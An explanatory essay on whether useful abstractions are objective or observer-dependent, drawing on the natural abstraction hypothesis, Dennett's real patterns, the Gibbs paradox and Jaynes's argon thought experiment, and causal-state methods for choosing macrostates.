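# Whether useful abstractions are objective features of the world or depend on the observer

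## What it means for an abstraction to be objective or observer-dependent

An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what is useful for some set of predictions. The temperature of a gas and the everyday concept of a tree are both abstractions. Physicists, philosophers and, more recently, AI researchers disagree about what determines these summaries. Some hold that the world fixes them, so any capable learner would arrive at the same ones. Others think they depend on the observer's senses, goals and computing power. An observer here is anything that measures and predicts, whether a person, an animal, an instrument or a neural network.

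The usual example is a box of gas. A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. The gas's microstate is a complete description of it, listing the position and velocity of every molecule using six numbers per molecule. An engineer records only the pressure, volume and temperature, and an enormous number of microstates share any given reading of those three. A macrostate is a set of microstates that an observer treats as the same, and a coarse-graining is a rule that sorts microstates into macrostates.

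A system can be coarse-grained in many ways. If we record only whether each molecule is in the left or right half of a box, a gas of four molecules has sixteen microstates. Counting the molecules on the left sorts these into five macrostates, which contain 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 microstates. Recording only whether that count is odd or even sorts them into two macrostates of eight. Both rules are exact, and neither is mathematically preferable. Yet a physicist would use the count, which gives the density in a large gas, and never the odd-or-even rule, whose result changes every time a molecule crosses the middle. The dispute is over what makes the count the better summary, and whether it is better for every observer.

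Information theory supplies the vocabulary. Entropy is the average number of yes-or-no answers (bits) that it takes to pin down an unknown X, given a probability p(x) for each possibility:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Mutual information is the amount by which learning Y reduces the entropy of X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

And X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when, for someone who already knows Z, learning Y does nothing to improve a prediction of X:

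P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

If the sixteen microstates are equally likely, their entropy is 4 bits. The count has about 2.03 bits of mutual information with the microstate, and the odd-or-even rule has 1 bit. Two slightly faulty thermometers in the same gas illustrate conditional independence. Their readings rise and fall together, but if you know the true temperature, one reading doesn't help you guess the other. None of the three formulas includes an observer, but they all need a probability distribution, which the formulas themselves don't supply.

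### Four ways to depend on an observer

An abstraction is observer-relative if its value or definition changes with the observer's sensors, goals or computing power. An abstraction can depend on one of these without depending on the others, and the essay *Abstractions are not Natural* has thought experiments that separate these kinds of dependence.

Which abstractions a learner forms can depend on its sensors. If two learners with the same goals explore the same surroundings, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera, the first may form a concept of blue and the second will not. Few people would conclude from this that blue is unreal. A defender of natural abstractions replied beneath the essay that humans cannot see infrared or radio waves either, but came to use both concepts once they were capable enough. So dependence on sensors may fade as a learner improves.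 It is also a fairly mild kind of dependence. An abstraction is means-relative if it varies only with the measurements and manipulations that are physically available, and not with anyone's beliefs.

Differences in goals are harder to reconcile with the view that abstractions are objective. The essay describes a game in which a player moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels and flips their colours. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Another scores for white pixels around the outer rim and black pixels in the inner square. Both have the same view of the grid and the same tight limit on the length of their programs. The first player should end up with the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second with "rim" and "middle". Nobody ran this as an experiment, but a different result is hard to imagine. One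 commenter pointed out that the example is weaker if both players share a board, because each then has to predict what the other will do and so has a use for the other's categories.

The same game shows the effect of computing power. A player with unlimited memory can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels and never needs the idea of a top half. Only a player limited to a short program has to group pixels together. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay by the researcher John Wentworth, pointed out that limits on computing also make goals matter more. The best way to compress a file without losing anything does not depend on what one wants from the file. A summary smaller than that has to leave something out, and the choice of what to leave out depends on what one wants.

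An abstraction can be objective even if the units used to express it are a human convention. People chose the metre, but the distance between two points doesn't depend on that choice. Similarly, 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius are the same temperature, and a simple formula converts between the scales without loss. Two observers who differ only in such conventions have the same abstraction.

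An abstraction could be called objective in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, every observer would have to use it. No abstraction meets that standard. *Abstractions are not Natural* claims that, for any abstraction, one can build a system that lacks it by changing the system's camera or its goals, and this seems right. In the weak sense, an abstraction is objective if it is the best summary of a given system for a given observer, with that observer's sensors, goals and computing limits. Which summary is best then depends on the system and the observer but not on anyone's opinion, just as whether a key fits a lock depends only on the key and the lock.

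This second standard is too easy to meet. Even a tarantula's summaries of its surroundings are objective in this sense. And if learners have to agree only when they are alike in every respect, the claim that they agree is trivial, a criticism the essay also makes. The interesting question is how far a learner's sensors, goals and computing power can change before its best summary changes too. The essay reports a suggestion by Alex Altair that small changes in a learner's goals might alter its abstractions only slightly, while altering them a lot would take exponentially different goals. That would be a substantive sense of "natural", but it still needs a way to measure differences in goals and in abstractions.

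### Three positions

Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), thinks that the world mostly determines which abstractions are useful. The title of one of Wentworth's talks, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, summarizes this view. Any small region of the world contains a vast amount of detail, and noise swamps nearly all of it before it can affect anything far away. The abstraction is the information that still has an effect at a distance. For example, if someone knows a resistor's resistance, and hence how its voltage and current are related, knowing how its molecules move doesn't help them predict a distant part of the circuit. On this view, an abstraction is a summary that makes far-apart details conditionally independent, and this definition doesn't refer to what any observer wants.

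In the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth grants that goals affect which abstractions a mind uses. An alien who watched Earth but cared about nothing on its surface, for example, would probably have no concept of a tree. But Wentworth claims that the available abstractions form a discrete set, which goals do not determine. A mind may use the concept of a tree or do without it, but there is no continuum of almost-trees for it to use instead.

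One commenter was unconvinced and asked why concepts wouldn't shift a little whenever a learner's values or senses shift a little. Wentworth replied with the example of a scatter of points that falls into six clumps. Different clustering algorithms will draw the edges differently, but they will find six groups, or three, or two, rather than a smooth range of groupings in between. That is a fair answer for things that do come in clumps, as trees plausibly do. It may not work for justice, since, as another commenter noted, human ideas of justice probably owe a good deal to the peculiar history of human social instincts.

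Another argument comes from language. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth observes that a baby picks up the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are so many conceivable ways to sort images into apples and non-apples that, by his rough count, learning the right one by brute force would take about 2 to the power of a million examples. So babies must be choosing from a much shorter list of candidate concepts. This seems right, but it doesn't show whether that list comes from the world babies share or from the brain design they share.

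Martín Soto puts more weight on the observer. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), an exchange with Wentworth, Soto suggests that pressure is a useful abstraction to humans because humans are themselves large-scale patterns and care about other large-scale patterns. Whether a summary is good depends on what data it summarizes and what it is used to predict, so a different summary may do better if either changes. Soto allows that capable observers might still agree in practice, but objects to treating their agreement as a property of the world alone.

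Human navigation offers some evidence that abstractions depend on the observer. A commenter on Wentworth's essay, drawing on a 1995 book by Hutchins, describes how traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress by imagining a third island off to the side and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency harbour, while the navigators had great difficulty with bird's-eye maps. Both groups were human and sailed the same ocean, but their tools gave them concepts that the other group could barely follow. Still, outsiders did eventually work out the method, which is all that Wentworth's position requires.

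Long before this exchange, the philosopher Daniel Dennett took a middle position in *Real Patterns* (1991), a paper on whether beliefs are real. Dennett began with simpler abstractions. One is the centre of population of the United States, the point with as many inhabitants to the north as to the south and as many to the east as to the west. Another is Dennett's lost sock centre, the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock Dennett ever lost. Both points are defined as exactly as a centre of gravity. But an engineer can use a ship's centre of gravity to work out how far the ship can lean before it capsizes, and nobody can work out anything from the sock centre. An abstraction can therefore be exact without being a good one, as the odd-or-even rule for the gas was.

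Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list. This part of Dennett's view makes patterns objective, because the shorter description can exist even if no one ever comes up with it. For example, a picture might have ten rows of ninety dots that form black and white bars, with some of the dots flipped at random. Transmitting it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "bars, with the following exceptions" takes fewer, unless there is so much noise that the list of exceptions cancels the saving. One could call the picture "F" and transmit a single letter, but a scheme with a name for every possible picture would need names 900 bits long.

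When there is more than one pattern to use, the choice between them can still depend on the observer. Dennett imagines two gamblers betting on the next dot. Jones bets on plain bars and accepts the errors. Brown has spotted some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Both get rich. Which pattern is preferable depends on how much errors matter and how much calculation the observer can do. Dennett thinks scientists make this trade-off all the time, for instance when they use Newton's mechanics where Einstein's would be more accurate.

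Some patterns are also visible only to someone who is trying to predict in the right terms. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a computer in this grid that plays chess. An observer who didn't know this would see a haze of dots, but one who guessed it could predict how the dots would change by working out White's best move, without tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals.

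Dennett argues that two people could interpret the same woman's beliefs differently, make different predictions about what she will do, even about whether she will kill herself, and have equally good records over the long run, with no deeper fact to settle which of them has her real beliefs. The two interpretations differ by more than a choice of units, as with Fahrenheit and Celsius, because they make different predictions. If Wentworth is right that abstractions form a discrete set, we would expect such cases to be uncommon, but Dennett does not estimate how often they occur. Even in physics, compression may not fully explain how different descriptions of the same material fit together, such as particles at one scale and a continuous fluid at another. Wallace (2024) concludes that real patterns explain part of this fit, and looks for the rest in the mathematical structure of the theories.

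### Two hypotheses about learners

By Dennett's test, one part of the world may contain many real patterns. Two hypotheses address the separate question of whether different learners would find the same ones.

Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* sets out the hypothesis that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, these low-dimensional summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same ones.

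*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their representations, the vectors of numbers they compute for their inputs, should become more alike as the models get larger and their data and tasks more diverse.

Either of the two claims could fail without the other. For example, networks might converge on a model of reality that has little to do with human concepts, which would support Huh and colleagues' claim but count against Wentworth's. Huh and colleagues also concede that much depends on the observer. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, so learners with different senses may never fully agree, and a system built for one narrow purpose may find shortcuts that no other system shares. Landau and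 Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish a modest reading of "reality", on which models come to share a statistical description of whatever generates their data, from a strong one, on which they recover the structure of reality itself. They argue that agreement between models is not enough to establish the strong reading, because two models can organise their inputs alike without this settling what their internal states represent.

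Whether abstractions depend on the observer matters in practice to researchers who study the inside of neural networks. They want to find which parts of a large network's numbers correspond to things people care about, a task known as ontology identification. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth points out that people care about trees and windows and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. If capable learners converge on human concepts, a network should contain something that corresponds to a tree, and a researcher with good enough tools should be able to find it. If learners do not converge, a network could predict the world very well using concepts that people have no words for, and nothing inside it might correspond to the trees in an instruction to protect them.

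## The argument from entropy: two observers of the same gas

Two competent physicists can watch the same gas, assign different changes in entropy to it, and both be right. This is surprising because if any abstractions are objective, we would expect them to include those of thermodynamics, such as the pressure, temperature and entropy that engineers use to design power stations. The case grew out of the Gibbs paradox, a puzzle about mixing that the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs discussed in the 1870s.

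Thermodynamic entropy is closely related to the entropy of information theory, but has different units. If a macrostate contains W equally likely microstates, its entropy is

S = k ln W

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin (J/K). One bit is then worth k ln 2, or about 10⁻²³ J/K. Nobody can count the microstates of a real gas one by one. In the laboratory, physicists measure changes in entropy instead, by adding heat slowly and reversibly and dividing the heat by the temperature.

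### Mixing two gases

Suppose a partition divides a box into equal halves, with one mole of helium (about 6 × 10²³ atoms) on the left and one mole of argon on the right, both at 300 kelvin and the same pressure. Someone pulls out the partition, and each gas spreads through the whole box. Every helium atom now has twice as much room, so the number of possible arrangements of N helium atoms goes up by a factor of 2ᴺ. The helium's entropy therefore rises by Nk ln 2. For one mole, Nk is the gas constant R, about 8.31 J/K, so the rise is about 5.8 J/K. The argon gains the same amount, and the total is

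ΔS = 2R ln 2 ≈ 11.5 J/K

The temperature, pressure and energy haven't changed, but the chance to obtain work from the mixing has gone. Mixing the gases slowly, using suitable pistons, could have produced work equal to the temperature times the entropy gain. This is about 3.5 kilojoules, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person five metres.

If both sides contain helium instead, the atoms still move across the middle, but the entropy does not increase and no work could have been extracted.

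Oddly, the gain doesn't depend on how different the gases are. If we replace the argon with gases more and more like helium, the gain stays at 11.5 J/K until the two gases are identical, when it drops to zero. But as Dieks (2012) explains, each particle has twice as many states available once the partition is gone, even if both sides held the same gas. A simple count of microstates therefore gives a gain of 2R ln 2 for identical gases, where thermodynamics gives zero.

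Physicists usually repair the count by treating identical particles as interchangeable, so that swapping two helium atoms doesn't produce a new microstate. The gain then shrinks to about 4 × 10⁻²² J/K, far too little to measure. *The Gibbs Paradox* (Saunders, 2018) argues that a solution of this kind works in classical physics as well as in quantum theory. A less familiar repair relies on the fact that dividing heat by temperature gives the entropy change in a closed container, where the number of particles is fixed, but not how entropy depends on that number. Physicists can therefore choose the dependence that makes twice as much gas have twice the entropy. Either repair leaves no measurable gain for identical gases, but neither settles how to treat two gases that differ in a way nobody can yet detect.

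### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, argues that Gibbs had already answered this question, but that the answer was missing from textbooks for a century. The answer depends on what we mean by restoring a gas to its original state. After helium and argon mix, restoring the original state means getting the helium back to the left and the argon back to the right. After helium mixes with helium, sliding the partition back in is enough, even if some atoms end up on the other side, because everything anyone was measuring is then as it was. The entropy change drops from 11.5 to zero because the standard for "restored" changes, which doesn't require any abrupt change in how the atoms move.

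Jaynes imagines that argon comes in two varieties, A1 and A2, which behave identically in every experiment anyone can do today. By chance, a mole of A1 sits on the left of the box and a mole of A2 on the right. A physicist named Bob removes the partition and assigns an entropy gain of zero. Every thermodynamic measurement he can make is consistent with that value.

In the next century, someone discovers whifnium, an imaginary element that A2 can pass through and A1 cannot. A second physicist, Alice, puts a whifnium piston beside the partition before removing the partition. The A2 spreads through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides, so it exerts no net push. The A1 can't get through, so it pushes the piston across the box while heat flows in to keep the temperature steady. Alice gets RT ln 2 of work, about 1.7 kilojoules. With a second piston of whafnium, which lets A1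 through and blocks A2, she gets 1.7 kilojoules more. The total is the work expected from an entropy gain of 11.5 J/K, so Alice is right as well.

If Alice lets the gases mix without using her pistons, the atoms may follow the same paths as for Bob. She still assigns an entropy gain of 11.5 J/K, because she could have used the mixing to do work. Jaynes concludes that energy is a property of the microstate but entropy is not. Entropy measures the size of the class of microstates in which an observer places the actual one, and Alice and Bob place it in different classes.

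If Bob watches Alice's pistons without knowing about the two varieties of argon, he sees the surroundings lose 3.5 kilojoules of heat, all of which turns into work, while the argon seems to end up just as it began. This seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids turning heat entirely into work with no other change. Someone who knew that A2 was itself a mixture could show Alice the same apparent violation. Jaynes therefore restates the second law as a claim that, for a chosen set of variables, nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating those variables alone. A physicist who sees an apparent violation should look for a variable he has missed. Whifnium is fictional, but Jaynes notes that the discovery of isotopes nearly made the story real and caused much confusion about whether to count their entropy of mixing.

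One formula gives both Alice's and Bob's answers. The entropy gain is k ln 2 times the number of molecules times the mutual information, in bits, between a molecule's variety and the side it started on. Mutual information here measures how much knowing a random molecule's variety tells an observer, on average, about its starting side. Alice can tell the side with certainty from the variety, so her figure is one bit. Bob sees only one variety, so his is zero. If the left side were 90% A1 and the right side 90% A2, Alice's figure would be 0.53 bits, which gives an entropy gain of 6.1 J/K. The gain shrinks smoothly as the compositions of the two sides become more alike.

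The formula also limits the entropy gain that an observer who sorts molecules by variety can assign to this mixing. The limit is 11.5 J/K, however many varieties the observer can tell apart, because which side a molecule started on is a single bit. Adlam (2023), in *Are Entropy Bounds Epistemic?*, considers a similar argument about the maximum entropy of a region of space. A limit that holds for every observer could be a fact about the system even if entropy varies with the observer.

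### Knowledge or pistons

Jaynes calls entropy "anthropomorphic" and ties it to human information, but doesn't mean this as a criticism. Jaynes observes that the number of fish you can catch is an objective fact, although it depends on what you know about fish.

But the argon example doesn't really support so much emphasis on information. Jaynes treats greater knowledge and greater control as two sides of the same thing, and in practice they often arrive together, but when someone has only one of them, control determines whether the gas does work. Bob could read a complete account of A1 and A2 and still get no work without whifnium. If a box has both pistons fitted and a weight attached, the pistons will lift the weight even if the box's owner has never heard of either variety of argon.

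The physicist Carlo Rovelli argues in *Relative information at the foundation of physics* (2013) that the relevant variables come from the way one physical system acts on another. If a gas pushes on a spring-loaded piston and warms a thermometer, only its volume, energy and pressure affect them. Thermodynamics then describes the interaction correctly, whatever anyone knows or chooses. In *Why do we remember the past and not the future?* (2014), Rovelli applies this to a box of air. One entropy function applies when the air interacts with an ordinary piston, and another applies when it interacts with a pair of pistons with filters, one for oxygen and one for nitrogen. Only the filtered pistons can exploit the entropy of mixing, which is about 4.3 J/K for a mole of air that is 79% nitrogen and 21% oxygen.

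This reply removes the dependence on minds but not on observers, as Rovelli's other example illustrates. A box contains balls that are black or white and also charged or neutral. In one arrangement, the white balls are all on the left and the charges are scattered at random. In another, the charged balls are all on the left and the colours are scattered. Someone with normal sight would say the first arrangement has low entropy and the second high entropy. A colour-blind person with an electrometer would say the reverse, and Rovelli counts both as right.

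Myrvold (2011), in *Statistical mechanics and thermodynamics*, traces a similar view back to James Clerk Maxwell and calls it means-relative. Maxwell wrote in 1878 that two gases thought to be the same might later turn out to differ, and that someone might find a way to separate them. Myrvold thinks it is misleading to call entropy subjective, because whether Alice owns a membrane is a matter of fact.

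But the Maxwellian view has more radical consequences. If people could go on refining their control over molecules without limit, there would be no final answer to how much the entropy of a gas had changed. An observer who could follow and steer every molecule would not need to distinguish work (energy transferred in an orderly way) from heat (energy transferred haphazardly). Such an observer would not need the concept of entropy either, much as the player with unlimited memory in the pixel game did not need a "top half".

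Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, resist that last step. In quantum mechanics, a system's average energy can change because something outside alters the forces on it, as when a piston moves, or because the system interacts with its environment. They identify the first kind of change with work and the second with heat, and neither definition refers to what looks orderly to a human. They also point out that people can now manipulate single molecules, which Maxwell could not, yet nobody has built an engine that exceeds the second law's efficiency limit. One explanation is Landauer's principle, which says that resetting one bit of memory raises entropy by at least k ln 2. A being that sorted molecules would therefore offset its gains when it cleared its records. Robertson and Prunkl acknowledge that philosophers dispute the proofs of this principle. Their definition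 of heat also needs a boundary between system and environment, so it still depends partly on how we divide up the world.

They then test entropy against the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of objectivity, on which a feature is more objective the less it varies between perspectives. The look of a flower fails the test because it differs between humans and bumblebees. The entropy of mixing seems to fail too, since it is 11.5 J/K for Alice and zero for Bob. Robertson and Prunkl reply by comparing entropy to time in special relativity, where observers in relative motion disagree about the time between two events but agree on what that time is in any given frame of reference. Similarly, everyone can agree on the entropy gain for an agent with the pistons and for an agent without them. Robertson and Prunkl conclude that such relative quantities are less fundamental than invariant ones but no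 less objective.

This is enough to answer the charge that entropy is a matter of opinion. It is not a very demanding standard, though, since everyone can also agree on how a flower looks to a bumblebee. The comparison with relativity is also imperfect. An exact formula converts times and distances between two moving frames in both directions. Alice's description, however, is strictly richer than Bob's, because she can get his by adding up the A1 and the A2, but he can't recover her two amounts from his total without extra information.

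Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, argue that thermodynamics seems subjective because its concepts are relational, and that those who appeal to objective quantum probabilities misdiagnose the worry. They illustrate this with passivity. A state is passive if nobody can get work out of it, on average, by varying the external controls and then returning them to where they started. Thermal equilibrium states remain passive however many copies are combined, which gives a way to identify them without mentioning anyone's ignorance. But passivity is still a relation between a state and a set of permitted operations.

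Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier would replace the choice between "objective" and "subjective" with a longer list of terms, including "epistemic", "relational" and "means-relative". The argon example shows why this is useful. Bob's belief that argon is a single gas is epistemic, the way whifnium blocks A1 is relational, and Alice's possession of a piston is means-relative. Changing Bob's belief alone would not change how much work comes out of the box.

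### Instruments of limited precision

Alice and Bob differ in what they can separate, but observers can also differ in how precisely they measure the same quantity. In *Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics*, Rubino, Brukner and Manzano (2025) showed how this precision affects work and irreversibility in small quantum systems.

The main example is a simulated system with twelve evenly spaced energy levels. A precise instrument distinguishes all twelve, while a coarse one sorts them into four groups of three. An observer with the coarse instrument takes the system in thermal equilibrium, measures which group it is in, and prepares it again as an even mixture of the three levels in that group. A constant force then acts for a fixed time, and the observer measures the energy again. The quantity of interest is the dissipated work, which is the work done beyond the change in free energy (the energy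 available for work at a fixed temperature) and indicates how irreversible the process was.

The coarse observer found more dissipated work than the precise one when the forces were weaker, but less when they were strongest. So the bias from poor resolution has no predictable direction, and it can make an irreversible process look reversible or a reversible one look irreversible.

The relations between the quantities came out the same at every resolution. The average work was never less than the change in free energy, ΔF, as the second law requires. A more detailed relation also held:

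P(W) / P̃(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

Here P(W) is the probability that the process takes work W, and P̃(−W) is the probability that the reversed process gives that amount back. The coarse and precise observers can both use this relation to calculate ΔF from measurements of work, and they get the same value.

The two observers assign different quantities to the gas but agree on the laws, and some of that agreement comes from the set-up. Rubino and colleagues give each group of levels an effective energy that depends on temperature, rather than the levels' average energy. For example, a group with levels at 1, 3 and 5 units gets an energy of 1.96 at a temperature of 1 and 2.87 at a temperature of 10 (in units where k is 1). This rule guarantees that the coarse and precise descriptions have the same free energy. It also uses the spacing of levels that the coarse instrument can't resolve, although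 Rubino and colleagues argue that consistency with the second law requires it.

Preparing the system afresh also changes it physically, so the two observers are not quite watching the same process. If the coarse observer skips that step, the detailed relation no longer holds in general, and the dissipated work no longer matches the standard measure of irreversibility. The detailed relation can also fail if the instrument's readings overlap, so that one energy level sometimes registers in two different groups. Rubino and colleagues report both limits. The laws are therefore the same for a large family of observers with well-behaved instruments, but not for all observers.

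### Is the gas a fair example?

All of this assumes that a gas is a good test case for claims about abstraction. There are several reasons to doubt that, some much stronger than others.

In classical physics, positions and momenta vary continuously, so a gas has infinitely many exact microstates. To get a finite number, physicists divide the possible positions and momenta into small cells and count the cells. Classical physics doesn't fix the size of a cell, so the entropy has no unique value. A critic might infer that the macroscopic variables are arbitrary too.

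The four molecules from the previous section show why this doesn't follow. Grouping their microstates by the number of molecules in the left half gave macrostates of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 microstates. If we divide the box into quarters instead of halves, each molecule has twice as many possible cells, and the same macrostates contain 16, 64, 96, 64 and 16 microstates. Every entropy rises by exactly 4 bits, so the differences between them stay the same.

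The same thing happens in a real gas. Jaynes gives the entropy of a simple gas, up to a constant for each particle, as

S = Nk [ln(V/N) + (3/2) ln(mkT/λ²)]

where V is the volume, m is the mass of a molecule and λ sets the size of a cell. Halving λ adds 3R ln 2, or about 17.3 J/K, for each mole of gas, whatever its temperature or volume. Temperature and pressure depend only on how entropy changes as energy and volume change:

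1/T = ∂S/∂E  and  P/T = ∂S/∂V

Adding a constant changes neither of them. It also cancels out of the mixing calculation, because it raises the entropy by 34.6 J/K both before and after mixing, so Alice still gets 11.5 J/K. But the added amount grows with the number of molecules, so anyone comparing a gas with its liquid has to use the same cell size for both. Quantum theory removes even the freedom to choose that size because, as Rovelli notes, Planck's constant supplies a natural one.

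So the choice of cell size doesn't matter, at least while the cells are much smaller than the differences we want to describe. The rule that groups cells into macrostates does matter. Separating A1 from A2 changes the entropy of mixing, and grouping arrangements of the four molecules by whether the number on the left is odd or even gives an entirely different summary. The Gibbs paradox already showed that we have this choice of rule, but the couplings largely settle it.

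Another doubt concerns the direction of time. The laws that govern molecules work equally well backwards, so they can't by themselves explain why entropy rises towards the future. Physicists usually add the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, which also helps to explain why anyone ever finds two gases unmixed. The direction in which a gas changes therefore depends on cosmology as well as on the gas. But this has little bearing on which summary of the gas to use. Nobody needs to know about the early universe to work out that a mole of gas at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre box has a pressure of about one atmosphere.

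Rovelli's own proposal is more of a threat. He conjectures that for almost any motion of a sufficiently rich system, and for either direction of time, entropy rises in that direction for some choice of macroscopic variables. If balls are bouncing around in a box and we paint red all those that start on the left, the average position of the red balls defines an entropy that rises as they spread out. If we instead paint red the balls that will be on the left at the end, the entropy falls. Rovelli suggests that the low entropy of the past may reflect how creatures like us are coupled to the universe.

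The mathematics of the example is sound, but its variables are peculiar. To say which molecules in a litre of air count as "red", we would need a list with about 2.5 × 10²² entries. By Dennett's test, a summary that takes so long to state achieves no compression. It is also hard to see what could physically respond to the difference between red molecules and the rest, since one oxygen molecule exerts the same forces as another. Rovelli avoids this problem by imagining small extra balls, each attracted only to its own subset of the large ones. The example shows that many coarse-grainings are mathematically possible, but not that ordinary matter has couplings that correspond to them.

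Another objection is that the usual counting argument for equilibrium assumes molecules don't interact, which is roughly true of a thin gas but false of liquids and solids. This limits the proof more than the abstraction, since a glass of water also has a temperature and a pressure. Long-range forces are a more serious problem. Jaynes points out that in systems with gravity or electric charge, the entropy of the whole may not be proportional to its size. The parts of such a system can affect one another at a distance, so they may no longer be independent given a few totals, and Wentworth's account of abstraction relies on that independence.

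Temperature doesn't correspond to any single microscopic property. The average energy per particle is about 1.5kT in helium and 2.7kT in a box of thermal radiation, so temperature can't be defined in general as average kinetic energy. This fits the view that temperature is an objective feature of the world at least as well as the view that it is only a convenient human summary, because an abstraction is supposed to drop details, and temperature does so unusually well. Two bodies at the same temperature exchange no net heat when they touch, whatever they are made of. An observer who had studied only gases and one who had studied only radiation could therefore put their thermometers together and find that they had the same concept.

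### From gases to other abstractions

The argon example refutes the idea that a system's microstate alone fixes its best summary, because the atoms can follow identical paths while the right entropy differs. It also shows that a summary can depend on the observer without being arbitrary. If Alice had ignored her pistons' effect on the gas, the missing heat would have revealed that her summary was wrong.

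Alice and Bob mostly agree. They give the same pressure, volume, temperature and energy, and Alice's new tool adds one variable without replacing any. Jaynes stresses that Bob's description stays correct for anyone who doesn't use the pistons. If better observers always refined the concepts of worse ones in this way, human concepts would survive as coarser versions of a much more capable learner's concepts. Rovelli's example of coloured and charged balls shows that this need not happen, because neither observer can derive the other's summary. The thermodynamics doesn't indicate which pattern is more common elsewhere. An observer who could see colour and measure charge could use both summaries, which gives some support to the idea that differences in sensors matter less as learners improve.

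The gas example is a much weaker guide to differences in goals. Alice and Bob both want to extract as much work as possible from the gas, and the amount they extract is a shared, exact measure of whether a summary has left out something important. There is no such measure for "tree", let alone "justice". A worse concept of a tree leads to somewhat worse predictions, and how much that matters depends on what the predictions are for.

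The appeal to couplings is incomplete even for a gas. A coupling determines which differences between microstates can affect an observer, but the observer may still group those differences in many ways, such as by the left-hand count or by the odd-or-even rule. The count is more useful because of how the gas moves. The physicists Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore start from this and look for good macrostates in a system's own dynamics.

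## Whether a system's own dynamics pick out its macrostates

Suppose we photograph a rolling ball once a second and write down only its position. We need two photographs to predict where the ball will be in the next one, because a single photograph doesn't reveal its velocity. If we write down both position and velocity each time, the earlier photographs add nothing. A variable has the Markov property if its present value predicts its future as well as its whole history does. Shalizi and Moore (2024), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, use this property to choose among the many ways of coarse-graining a system.

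Shalizi and Moore argue that macrostates are both subjective and objective. An observer's interests and instruments determine what the observer measures and tries to predict. Given those choices, the system's dynamics (the rules by which its microstate changes) determine which summary of the microstate is best. Shalizi and Moore reject the purely subjective view, which they attribute to Jaynes, because it seems to imply that an ice cube melts when someone becomes ignorant enough about it. They also reject the purely objective view that there is a single correct set of macrostates, because physicists can describe the same fluid by its totals or by its density at every point, and both descriptions work.

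### Causal states

The method starts from a record of observations, such as a series of pressure readings. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2)

Sorting histories this way discards every difference that doesn't help predict what the observer will see next. The causal state always has the Markov property because it already contains all the predictive information in the history.

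Shalizi and Moore call the result the "unique maximal partition" of the microstates. "Maximal" refers to the size of the groups, not the amount of detail. Causal states are the coarsest groups that keep all the information past observations contain about future ones. Any other sorting that keeps this information makes the same distinctions and adds unnecessary ones, apart from cases with zero probability. Without the requirement to keep this information, the coarsest choice would put every microstate into one group, and the prediction that the system will stay in that group would always be correct but useless.

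Comparing the causal states with the original observations can show whether the observer measured too little or too much. For a gas near equilibrium, pressure, volume and temperature are enough, because they already predict their own future values. A magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it met earlier, but we don't need that history if we also measure the magnet's current magnetization. In some liquid crystals, rod-shaped molecules line up along an axis but have no head or tail, so if an instrument also reported which way they pointed along that axis, the result would be random. In each case, the physics of the material determines what, if anything, to add or remove.

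Each question therefore determines a unique set of causal states, but different questions generally lead to different sets, and nature, as Shalizi and Moore put it, "has no preferred questions".

### Two bits that flip at random

In a system of two bits, each bit is 0 or 1 and flips with probability 0.1 at every step, independently of the other. The four microstates are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and in the long run they are equally common. One observer might track the first bit, another the second, and a third only whether the two bits differ. This last variable changes when exactly one bit flips, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

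If a variable takes two values equally often and changes with probability p, the mutual information between its present value and its next one is

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Both bits together carry twice the information of one, because the bits are independent.

| What the observer tracks | Chance of a change per step | Information about its own next value |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 0.10 | 0.53 bits |
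| Second bit | 0.10 | 0.53 bits |
| Whether the bits differ | 0.18 | 0.32 bits |
| Both bits | 0.19 | 1.06 bits |

All four have the Markov property. Someone who tracks only whether the bits differ couldn't predict this any better by looking at the bits themselves, because the chance of a change is 0.18 in every microstate.

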